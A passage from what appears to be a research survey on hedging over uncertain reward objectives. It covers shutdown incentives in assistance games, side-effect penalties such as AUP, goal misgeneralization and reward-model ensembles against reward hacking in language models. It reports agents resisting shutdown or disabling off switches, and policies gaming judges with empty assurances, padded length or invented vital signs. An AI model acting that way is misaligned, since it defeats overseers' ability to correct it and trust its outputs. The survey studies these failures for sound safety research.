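Defenders of assistance games reply that the AI in this example fails for a different reason, because its hypotheses omit the true objective. An AI that included the true objective and learned it correctly would refuse to shut down only when refusing was better for people. Critics answer that designers want an off switch precisely because they don't trust themselves to get the hypotheses right. Both sides can therefore agree that uncertainty isn't a substitute for including the true objective. They differ more on whether uncertainty can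 provide enough safety while the system still has a lot to learn.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this process in a simulated game in which a robot learned what a person wanted from the person's orders. As it learned, the robot obeyed less and achieved more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It did better than a robot that always obeyed, as long as its model included every feature the person cared about. If the model lacked some of those features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made it obey more, but it still eventually reached the best possible result.

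Adding features is therefore a fairly safe way to widen the set of hypotheses, at least in this game, but adding negated rewards is not. The robot assumed that the person tended to give good orders, which already ruled out the negated reward.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it fits its model to that order alone and checks whether it would take the same action using the fitted model. With a good model it nearly always would, so the robot keeps obeying if the check often fails. Carey describes a system that passes a similar test and still fails. It can't tell two actions apart, so its predictions seem perfect when people repeatedly choose the better one. When it acts alone, it always takes the worse one, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the better action.

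More conditions are needed when the person and the system know different things. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, a system in an assistance game will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person doesn't request shutdown needlessly and that the system knows everything the person has observed. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work showing that private information can lead even a well-aligned system to resist.

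#### Shutdown that doesn't depend on the hypotheses

Carey would prefer a small, separately verified module that shuts the system down on command even if the rest of the system is full of errors. In the sign-error game, the person can then order the safe action and, if the system disobeys, shut it down before it does harm. This earns 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

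The module fails if the system can avoid situations where it would receive the shutdown command. A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid them, but the system then shuts down even when it is working properly. Carey also tries a shutdown reward exactly equal to what the system expected from continuing. The system then accepts shutdown if avoiding the module would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the module if that would leave it slightly better off.

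More recent work also tries to separate shutdown from the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the system is working on. *The Oversight Game* describes a framework that ranks objectives in strict order of priority and provably meets criteria for accepting correction without any uncertainty about preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) relaxes an earlier requirement that systems never try to cause a shutdown request, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage such a request.

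A very wide set of hypotheses is less of a problem if people can correct the system. Turner considers a system that people switch to the best policy for the true reward after t steps. If the system can always return to its starting state within k steps of the switch, its proportional regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward is. With γ = 0.99 and t = k = 10, it loses at most about 18% of the attainable value, even though the set contains every reward function and its opposite. But if the first move is irreversible, the correction may come too late, and in the worst case the system can lose all the attainable value.

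## Experiments in small simulated environments

Researchers can't easily test whether a hedge protects an objective that nobody can write down. In a small simulated world, they can write the true reward themselves, hide it from the learner, and then measure how much true reward the learner's policy loses.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider a designer who writes a reward with certain training environments in mind. Their robot assumes only that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in those environments. They model the true reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The probability that the designer would state a given reward is proportional to exp(β·w·φ), where φ is the vector of average feature totals for the behaviour that reward produces in training, and β measures the designer's skill.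 Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over w.

Inverse Reward Design tested hedging across reward hypotheses on a grid called Lavaland, where the true reward is to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 5% lava. Because the training map has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there, and the robot can't infer it from the stated reward. The robot instead samples many possible weights and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. It crossed lava much less often than a robot that maximized the stated reward. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized.

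The robot can pick the worst sampled reward function once for the whole path or separately at each step. Picking separately is more cautious, like taking the minimum for each response, but it worked much better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this made up for having few samples. Suppose a path crosses five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward function penalizes each terrain with a probability of one half. With 20 samples, there is only a 47% chance that at least one penalizes all five terrains, but each terrain will almost certainly be penalized by at least one.

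Results also depended on where the designers set the zero point of each reward function. The best choice assigned zero to the average features seen in training, so the robot fell back on familiar behaviour when the sampled reward functions gave conflicting values. The same caution would make it avoid unfamiliar things that were valuable, such as a pot of gold.

### Choosing how much caution to buy

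*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents a method that lets designers set the level of caution. It maximizes λ times a policy's average value plus 1 − λ times its average over the worst tail of reward hypotheses. This is a linear program, and problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds to solve on a laptop.

In the first test, a factory can replace a machine's parts or do nothing in each of four stages of wear. The test used 2,000 reward functions sampled from a prior in which doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1, which considers only average value, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, which considers only the tail (here the worst 1%, or 20 samples), it always replaced them in the most worn stage and sometimes in the two stages before. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved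 the tail while giving up a little average value.

The second test was a grid of red and white cells with a single demonstration that stayed on white. This showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. A policy that maximized its value over the worst 5% of hypotheses took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. With the same hypotheses and the same 5% tail, a policy that instead maximized its gain over the demonstrator avoided red completely.

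Both policies did better than two earlier methods, one that ignored risk and one that used maximin. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on rewards drawn from the learner's posterior, not on one true reward, so the comparison shows that the optimization works but not that the posterior was right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method and explains that a policy trained this way can imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and do better than the demonstrator where the reward is clear.

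### Training against the worst of several networks

In both experiments, the designers had chosen the features that could matter. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) instead got their hypotheses by training 2,000 neural networks on the same rewards from different random starting points. Their k-of-N rule samples N of the networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, improves the policy on those, and repeats. With k = 1 and N = 20, this is close to maximin, and with k = N, it optimizes average performance across the networks.

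The learner sees a picture of a handwritten digit and earns a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training, the researchers showed it pictures of clothing. The networks' estimates of the value of help still matched, but their estimates for everything else differed. When the learner handled each picture as a separate problem, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help 89% of the time, compared with about 2% for policies that each relied on a single network. On digits, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help 2% of the time, and its accuracy stayed between 96% and 99%.

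When one policy had to handle all the clothing pictures together, it requested help only 29% of the time. This approach is less cautious because a network that predicts a guess will fail on one picture may predict that it will succeed on another. But if no digit is a correct label for clothing, guessing earns nothing on any of the pictures.

In a driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches on familiar roads, but on the road itself in new situations. Cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles than policies based on the average predicted reward, which almost always drove at full speed. Some of the reward networks had generalized from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the worst-case rule gave those networks more influence. Mohammedalamen and colleagues defined no true reward for the new situations, so they could judge whether the behaviour looked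 cautious but could not measure its regret. Their method also requires a table of every state.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, don't try to list plausible rewards at all. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses randomly drawn rewards and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could still attain under random reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

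R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose two random rewards each have an attainable value of 10 if the agent waits. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers one of these values to 4. The change is 6 out of a total of 20, so with the default λ of 0.67 the agent receives a penalty of 0.2 for the action.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) was tested in five grid worlds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, and a score hidden from the agent subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. The table shows which versions of AUP achieved the best outcome in each world.

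| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| AUP without a model of the environment | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Penalty only for lost ability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Comparison with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

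The failures come from details of the penalty. An agent that stays on can pursue more goals than one that is off, so a penalty that counts only lost ability doesn't discourage it from disabling its off switch. In the vase world, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The version that compared the outcome with what would have happened if it had never acted then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed, because that reduced its penalty. The version without a model looked only one step ahead. With γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 per step for staying on is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step first, so the penalty for disabling it was tiny.

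The experiments used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough in the crate world. None of them had to resemble the true reward, which makes AUP an exception to the realizability requirement. AUP works because irreversible damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. For the same reason, it doesn't penalize a harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged. AUP also needs a well-chosen λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to pursue any other goal.

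*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and found that a single random reward was enough to avoid many side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

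### Minimax regret over rewards inferred from demonstrations

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) applies minimax regret over a set of rewards to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The usual approach picks the one reward that best explains the demonstrations. PAGAR keeps every reward under which the demonstrations do well enough, and looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret over that set.

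In one worked example, a policy succeeds if it reaches each of two places within five steps with at least 50% probability. The candidate rewards are weighted averages of a reward for reaching the first place and one for reaching the second. The best-fitting candidate puts all its weight on the first place. Its optimal policy always takes the action that favours that place, so it reaches the second less than 25% of the time and fails. A successful policy must take that action between 50% and 70% of the time. Minimax regret produced such a policy once the set of candidate rewards was wide enough.

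A candidate reward is aligned if every policy whose value is within some margin m of the best succeeds at the task. If the set contains an aligned reward and some policy has regret below m under every candidate, the minimax-regret policy is guaranteed to succeed. Its largest regret must also be below m, so its value is within m of the best under the aligned reward. The designers don't need to know which candidate is aligned, and the set doesn't have to include the exact true reward.

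If the set contains only rewards under which the expert's regret is at most some tolerance, the expert's policy meets the condition whenever the tolerance is below m. The tolerance must also be large enough for the set to include an aligned reward, and designers don't know either limit. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on the results. This is possible only if someone can tell whether the policy succeeded.

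The algorithm trains two policies, an antagonist and a protagonist, along with a reward network. It trains the antagonist to score as high as possible under the current reward. It trains the reward network to widen the antagonist's lead over the protagonist while still giving the demonstrations a high score, and it trains the protagonist to close that gap.

Experiments with PAGAR used small mazes with randomly placed objects, where the agent could see only a small area in front of it. The true reward was for reaching the target, but the learner never saw this reward. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR learned good policies from less experience than GAIL and VAIL, two methods that train against a single learned reward. It kept its advantage over VAIL with only one demonstration. PAGAR also did better when the demonstrations came from one kind of maze and the agent had to learn in mazes with a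 different layout, a change that can make a single learned reward fail.

Gains were smaller in simulated robot control. Zhou and Li added PAGAR to RECOIL, an existing method that learns from recorded data, and the table shows average scores over four runs.

| Simulated body | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.9 | 111.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.8 | 92.9 |
| Walker | 108.4 | 108.4 |
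| Ant | 113.3 | 121.0 |

For the half-cheetah, the spread between runs also fell from 17.6 to 0.1, which is consistent with hedging, but there were only four runs. These experiments measure average performance under one true reward, not maximum regret over the candidates, so they don't show how close the algorithm came to the minimax policy. In the maze experiments, the protagonist also learned from the antagonist's experience, which may explain some of its faster learning.

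### Training where regret is largest

A learner can also end up with the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

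Each maze is called a level. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, loses more than C under the true goal. Suppose that a share α of training levels and a share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, that pursuing the proxy goal does no harm in the other levels, and that returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over training levels. If α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best average may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than βC in deployment. Such a policy loses nothing on most training levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average training loss is at most α. For example, if α = 1%, C = 0.5 and every deployment level is a distinguishing level, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training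 but more than 0.5 in deployment.

The second theorem is that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible has an average regret of at most ε in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret in any level. The lowest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level and so on average.

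This hedges over situations rather than rewards, so it loses nothing in the ideal case. The mouse can see where the cheese is, but a policy that hedges over reward hypotheses can't observe which one is true, so it may have to compromise. The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in every level, including the rare ones. If the reward were wrong in those levels, training on them would teach the wrong goal more thoroughly.

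Maximin doesn't give the same protection as minimax regret, because an opponent that minimizes return can show the mouse only mazes with no route to the cheese. Every policy has zero regret in those mazes, so an opponent that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

#### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes on a 15 × 15 grid. In the first environment, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which made reaching the dish a proxy goal. In the third, the mouse earned reward by opening chests with keys. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, while deployment levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys would waste time collecting more than it needed.

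The baseline trained on randomly drawn levels. The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, PLR, could only reuse levels it had already drawn, while another, ACCEL, also made small edits to them. To estimate regret in a level, the researchers subtracted the policy's current return from either the highest return ever achieved there or the true maximum, which they computed with a separate algorithm.

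Random training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to learn the right goal in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

The other regret-based methods failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because they could not store levels they had never sampled. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, ACCEL learned the right goal even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

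The worst failure was in the chest environment, where ACCEL did worse than random training when it estimated the maximum return from past returns. With few chests, the mouse seldom earned a high return by chance. Suppose the mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. ACCEL would then drop a level that could have corrected the mouse's goal.

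Later work has therefore concentrated on better estimates of regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge and warns that it can also favour levels where the agent does badly by chance. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that two common estimates performed poorly when a level generator optimized them directly. It proposes an estimate based on a lower bound on regret, and this worked better both for generating levels and for choosing which to replay.

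Liu and colleagues suggest adapting these training methods to their proposal for minimax regret over the correlation ρ by sampling different values of ρ. The policy can't observe ρ, so it might again have to compromise.

### Where the hypotheses come from

These experiments show that hedging can work when the hypotheses include the true reward or something close enough to it. They can't show how often that happens outside a simulator, because the researchers who wrote the true reward also chose the features, training data or levels. In the simplest version of Lavaland, for example, the robot had a lava detector even though, in the scenario, the designer had never thought of lava.

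Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried removing the detectors, leaving the robot only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the designer first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and the target, both robots crossed lava more often, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. They add that a robot that saw only each terrain's colour values probably could not represent any reward close to the true one.

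Training many networks removes the need to list features, but their disagreement is useful only if they have learned enough. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues used only 1% of the digit images, the worst-case rule no longer made the learner more cautious, because the networks had not learned that asking for help always gives the same reward. With 10% of the images, the rule had a larger effect than with the full set.

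A more direct approach would be to find out which wrong goals a training process tends to produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether researchers can predict these goals from the training process. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on over 250 unfamiliar environments. Reliable predictions would help designers choose levels that distinguish between possible goals before deployment, but the designers would still need to know the right reward in those levels.

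## Experiments with language models

Researchers who experiment with language models can't write down the true reward, so they need a stand-in for it. Most use a larger "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues did. Some instead train on tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics.

### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, prevent reward hacking in language models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters judged pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in one version the researchers flipped 25% of the gold model's labels. They then trained five reward models that saw the same data in different orders and otherwise differed only in the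 random starting values of their final layer.

The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty. They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell under the mean when the labels were noisy. One reward model that badly overrates a response can raise the mean but not the minimum.

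Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

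Two features of this design favour ensembles. The flipped labels were random, so they contained no false pattern for all five members to learn, whereas real annotators can make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers. The researchers also compared final scores, after single reward models had begun to overoptimize. Stopping earlier would have reduced the loss, so part of the 75% comes from training for too long.

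### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion the same year, using preferences from human annotators for two of their three tasks. From their 25 reward models for each task and size, they built some ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and others whose members didn't. Because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary, they added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulled all the models' scores toward the same zero.

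The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles use the mean of five scores.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

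Combining reward models with different pretraining produced at least roughly twice the gain of combining models with the same pretraining. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, a model gave the summaries it had picked an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. If the lowest figure is closest to the truth, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53, and comparing its scores with those of a second model with the same pretraining would reveal less than half of that error. Reward training builds on features learned in pretraining, so models that share those features tend to overrate the same responses.

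Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving suspected this problem in 2022. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), they found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, and they attributed this partly to the members' shared language model.

A single larger reward model often did as well as an ensemble, so an ensemble is not clearly the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. Five models of 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) won 85.0% of the time, about the same as one model with 3 billion. Five of the smallest models did much worse than one model with 770 million. In a dialogue task, however, five models of 770 million did slightly better than one of 3 billion, with 79.2% against 77.9%.

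In reinforcement learning, too, ensembles with different pretraining gave the best balance between reward and distance from the original policy, but at the smallest size they still allowed reward hacking. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the evaluator's score for summaries fell from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of five such models and from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single model.

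A language model evaluator that was not trained on the preference data found more reward hacking than the original evaluator, which was trained on the same data as the reward models.

### Flaws that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensembles failed to prevent, and found five:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them.
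- Summaries became twice as long.
- The longest stretch of text that a summary shared with its source also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote much shorter summaries.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers.

In the preference data, annotators chose summaries that were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Every reward model learned this slight preference and applied it to lengths far beyond those in the data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad. They disagree much less far from the training data, where they can all extrapolate the same mistake.

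In the factual-consistency task, all the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries without numbers, which contain little that could be wrong. Ensembles gave only small improvements on this task, and different pretraining made little difference.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why ensembles help. If a proxy is close to the true reward on the original policy's responses, a policy trained on the proxy also gains true reward. The paper also proves the rate at which averaging more reward models improves the proxy. But averaging can't remove a preference for long summaries that all the reward models share.

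### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring every response with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as using one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one network with three final layers and took the lowest of the three scores. With a policy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, this did about as well as three separate reward models. But an error in the shared network is likely to affect all three scores.

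Another method averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, so developers have to run only one reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model, and combined it with the earlier ones. Averaging parameters, averaging scores and taking the minimum score all gave similar results. Larger reward models benefited more from being combined.

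Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles still help when developers keep retraining the reward model. Wolf and colleagues found that training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far mattered much more than using an ensemble. Every design still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", trained them on preferences, and merged them into one network. In most settings, the merged model led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models or parameter averaging, though the gold score still peaked and then fell. The reward models were weak, however. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, a single model picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The mean of an ensemble reached 55.0% and the merged model 57.6%.

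### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask an existing language model to judge answers, without training a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of its probability of answering yes as the reward. The policy had 4 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the policy acted as its own judge, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a policy trained on the correct answers.

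With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer many times.

The researchers then used a committee of four judges: the policy itself and three models from other developers (Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral). These differ far more than models pretrained with different random seeds. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy still collapsed as the committee's reward rose, because the policy had learned ways of writing that most of the judges rated highly.

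This collapse is more striking because Rentschler and Roberts averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which gives extra weight to a judge whose probability is much lower than the others'. If three judges give a 90% probability of yes and the fourth gives 1%, the answer gets the same reward as if all four had given 29%. An ordinary average would be 68%. They didn't test using the lowest probability as the reward, which would require the policy to get a high probability from every judge.

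Giving the judge a small number of correct answers helped more than adding three extra judges. Accuracy remained stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it did so for 1%. These answers gave the judge information it could not have got from other models' opinions.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the number of judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on the same kind of maths problems, using one judge at a time. Wang measured how many wrong answers each judge accepted before training, and then what share of the remaining wrong answers the policy learned to get past it. The table shows this share for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy after 101 to 150 training steps.

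| Judge | Additional wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 85% |

The three largest judges are similar in size, but their results range from 37% to 85%. A majority vote among those three could be worse than using the best one alone, because the policy could win by persuading the two weaker judges.

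Wang's results also show that a short experiment can miss reward hacking. The share reached 30% after about 17 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, but took about 49 with the 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family. If training had stopped after 40 steps, the larger judge would have looked much safer than it was.

### Does early caution make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a more cautious first stage of training leads to more reward hacking in the second. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy on recorded preferences, using a setting β that controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its reference policy. They then trained each version on maths problems, with the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

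The measure of damage compares growth in the reward models' score with growth in accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It sums the differences only where the score has grown more. The damage was 31.1 for β = 0.31, 43.0 for β = 1.00 and 145.8 for β = 2.38.

This is weak evidence. The study reports one damage figure for each β and no variation between random seeds. Three numbers would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, yet Sahoo and colleagues report the trend as statistically significant at the 5% level. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in both stages.

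The damage measure also has a problem. For most of the training, accuracy had grown more than the reward models' score, which is the opposite of reward hacking. With the lowest β, the score's growth minus accuracy's growth reached −3 million. The formula divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant, so it can produce a number that large if the first batch contained no correct answers. Because the measure ignores negative differences, the low damage score for that run may be an artefact of the division.

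Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and therefore easier to push toward the reward models' errors. But the responses were almost equally varied in all three versions, and the proof in their appendix implies that a higher β should make them more varied.

The experiment also doesn't test pessimism over an ensemble, because the policy trained on the average of three scores without any penalty for disagreement. Nor did the researchers compare the ensemble with a single reward model. At most, the study suggests that keeping a policy close to its reference at first doesn't guarantee that later training will be safe.

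### Choosing which responses to check

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of plausible rewards to decide which responses experts should check. Developers often have a cheap judge and can afford only a few expert labels to correct it. If they label typical responses from the original model, they may miss the judge's worst errors, which can occur on responses that are rare at first but become common once training rewards them.

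Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge, and ρ the distribution from which the developers draw responses to label. Let π_f be the policy that results from training on a reward f with a KL penalty of weight λ, and let J be a policy's true reward minus that penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

J(π_h) − J(π_r) ≤ (1/2λ) · C · Var_ρ(h − r).

The left side is the regret from training on r instead of h. Var_ρ(h − r) measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of responses the experts labelled. C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a trained policy to its probability under ρ, taken over all responses and all rewards on the straight line from r to h.

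To derive the bound, we move the reward along this line from r, at t = 0, to h, at t = 1. The regret equals 1/λ times the integral over t of (1 − t) times the variance of h − r under the policy at t. No response is more than C times as likely under any of these policies as under ρ, so each variance is at most C times the variance under ρ. The factor (1 − t) integrates to 1/2.

Since h is unknown, the developers have to keep C small for every plausible reward. They take each response's highest probability under any policy that a plausible reward could produce, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a distribution called the envelope. Suppose one plausible reward leads to a policy that gives response X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and another leads to the reverse. The envelope draws X and Y equally often, so C is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for both rewards. If the developers drew responses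 from the first policy, C would be 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the second reward.

No other distribution can do better. For a given C, each response needs a probability of at least its highest probability divided by C. These minimum probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so C must be at least the sum of the highest probabilities, which is 1.8 here.

In practice, the plausible rewards are those that differ from the judge by limited amounts. The envelope then resembles the policy that training on the uncorrected judge would produce, but gives more weight to that policy's rarer responses. The method still depends on realizability, because it assumes that the true reward lies within these limits. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this.

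The method was tested on medical notes written from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the policy to invent measurements such as blood pressure. A language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the policy was then trained with the revised judge for 128 updates. The table averages three runs.

| | Before training | Eight notes from the original model | Eight notes from the envelope |
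|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least three invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality score | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented a large increase in invented measurements, but the notes were barely better than before training. The "expert" labels and the quality scores came from another language model, not from doctors.

In a second test, a model with 27 billion parameters answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The model agreed with the user 3.1% of the time. Optimizing for a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary responses, the error rate was still above 33%, but 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question and calculated the effect of training exactly instead of training the model. This isolates the effect of choosing the labels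 but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

Envelope sampling resembles Regan and Boutilier's method of asking about the rewards most likely to change the policy. Both use a set of reward hypotheses to choose what information to gather. This can help even when no policy does well under every hypothesis.

### How large is the benefit?

The studies that trained policies on committees differ in what they used in place of the true objective.

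| Study | Policy size | Committee | Stand-in for the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 5 reward models of up to 1.3 billion | 7-billion reward model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 770 million for summaries | 5 reward models of up to 3 billion | Larger reward model and a language model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 3 final layers on a 1.3-billion network | 6.7-billion reward model |
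| Wolf and colleagues | 410 million | Up to 4 reward models of 70 or 160 million | 7-billion reward model |
| Rentschler and Roberts | 4 billion | 4 language models | Correct answers |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 14 billion | 3 reward models of 1.7 billion | Correct answers |

The largest gain, 75%, comes from an experiment with random label errors and small reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests with human preferences and their largest reward models, five differently pretrained models raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points on summaries and 3.7 on dialogue. Liu and colleagues' baseline ensemble also improved the true reward only slightly.

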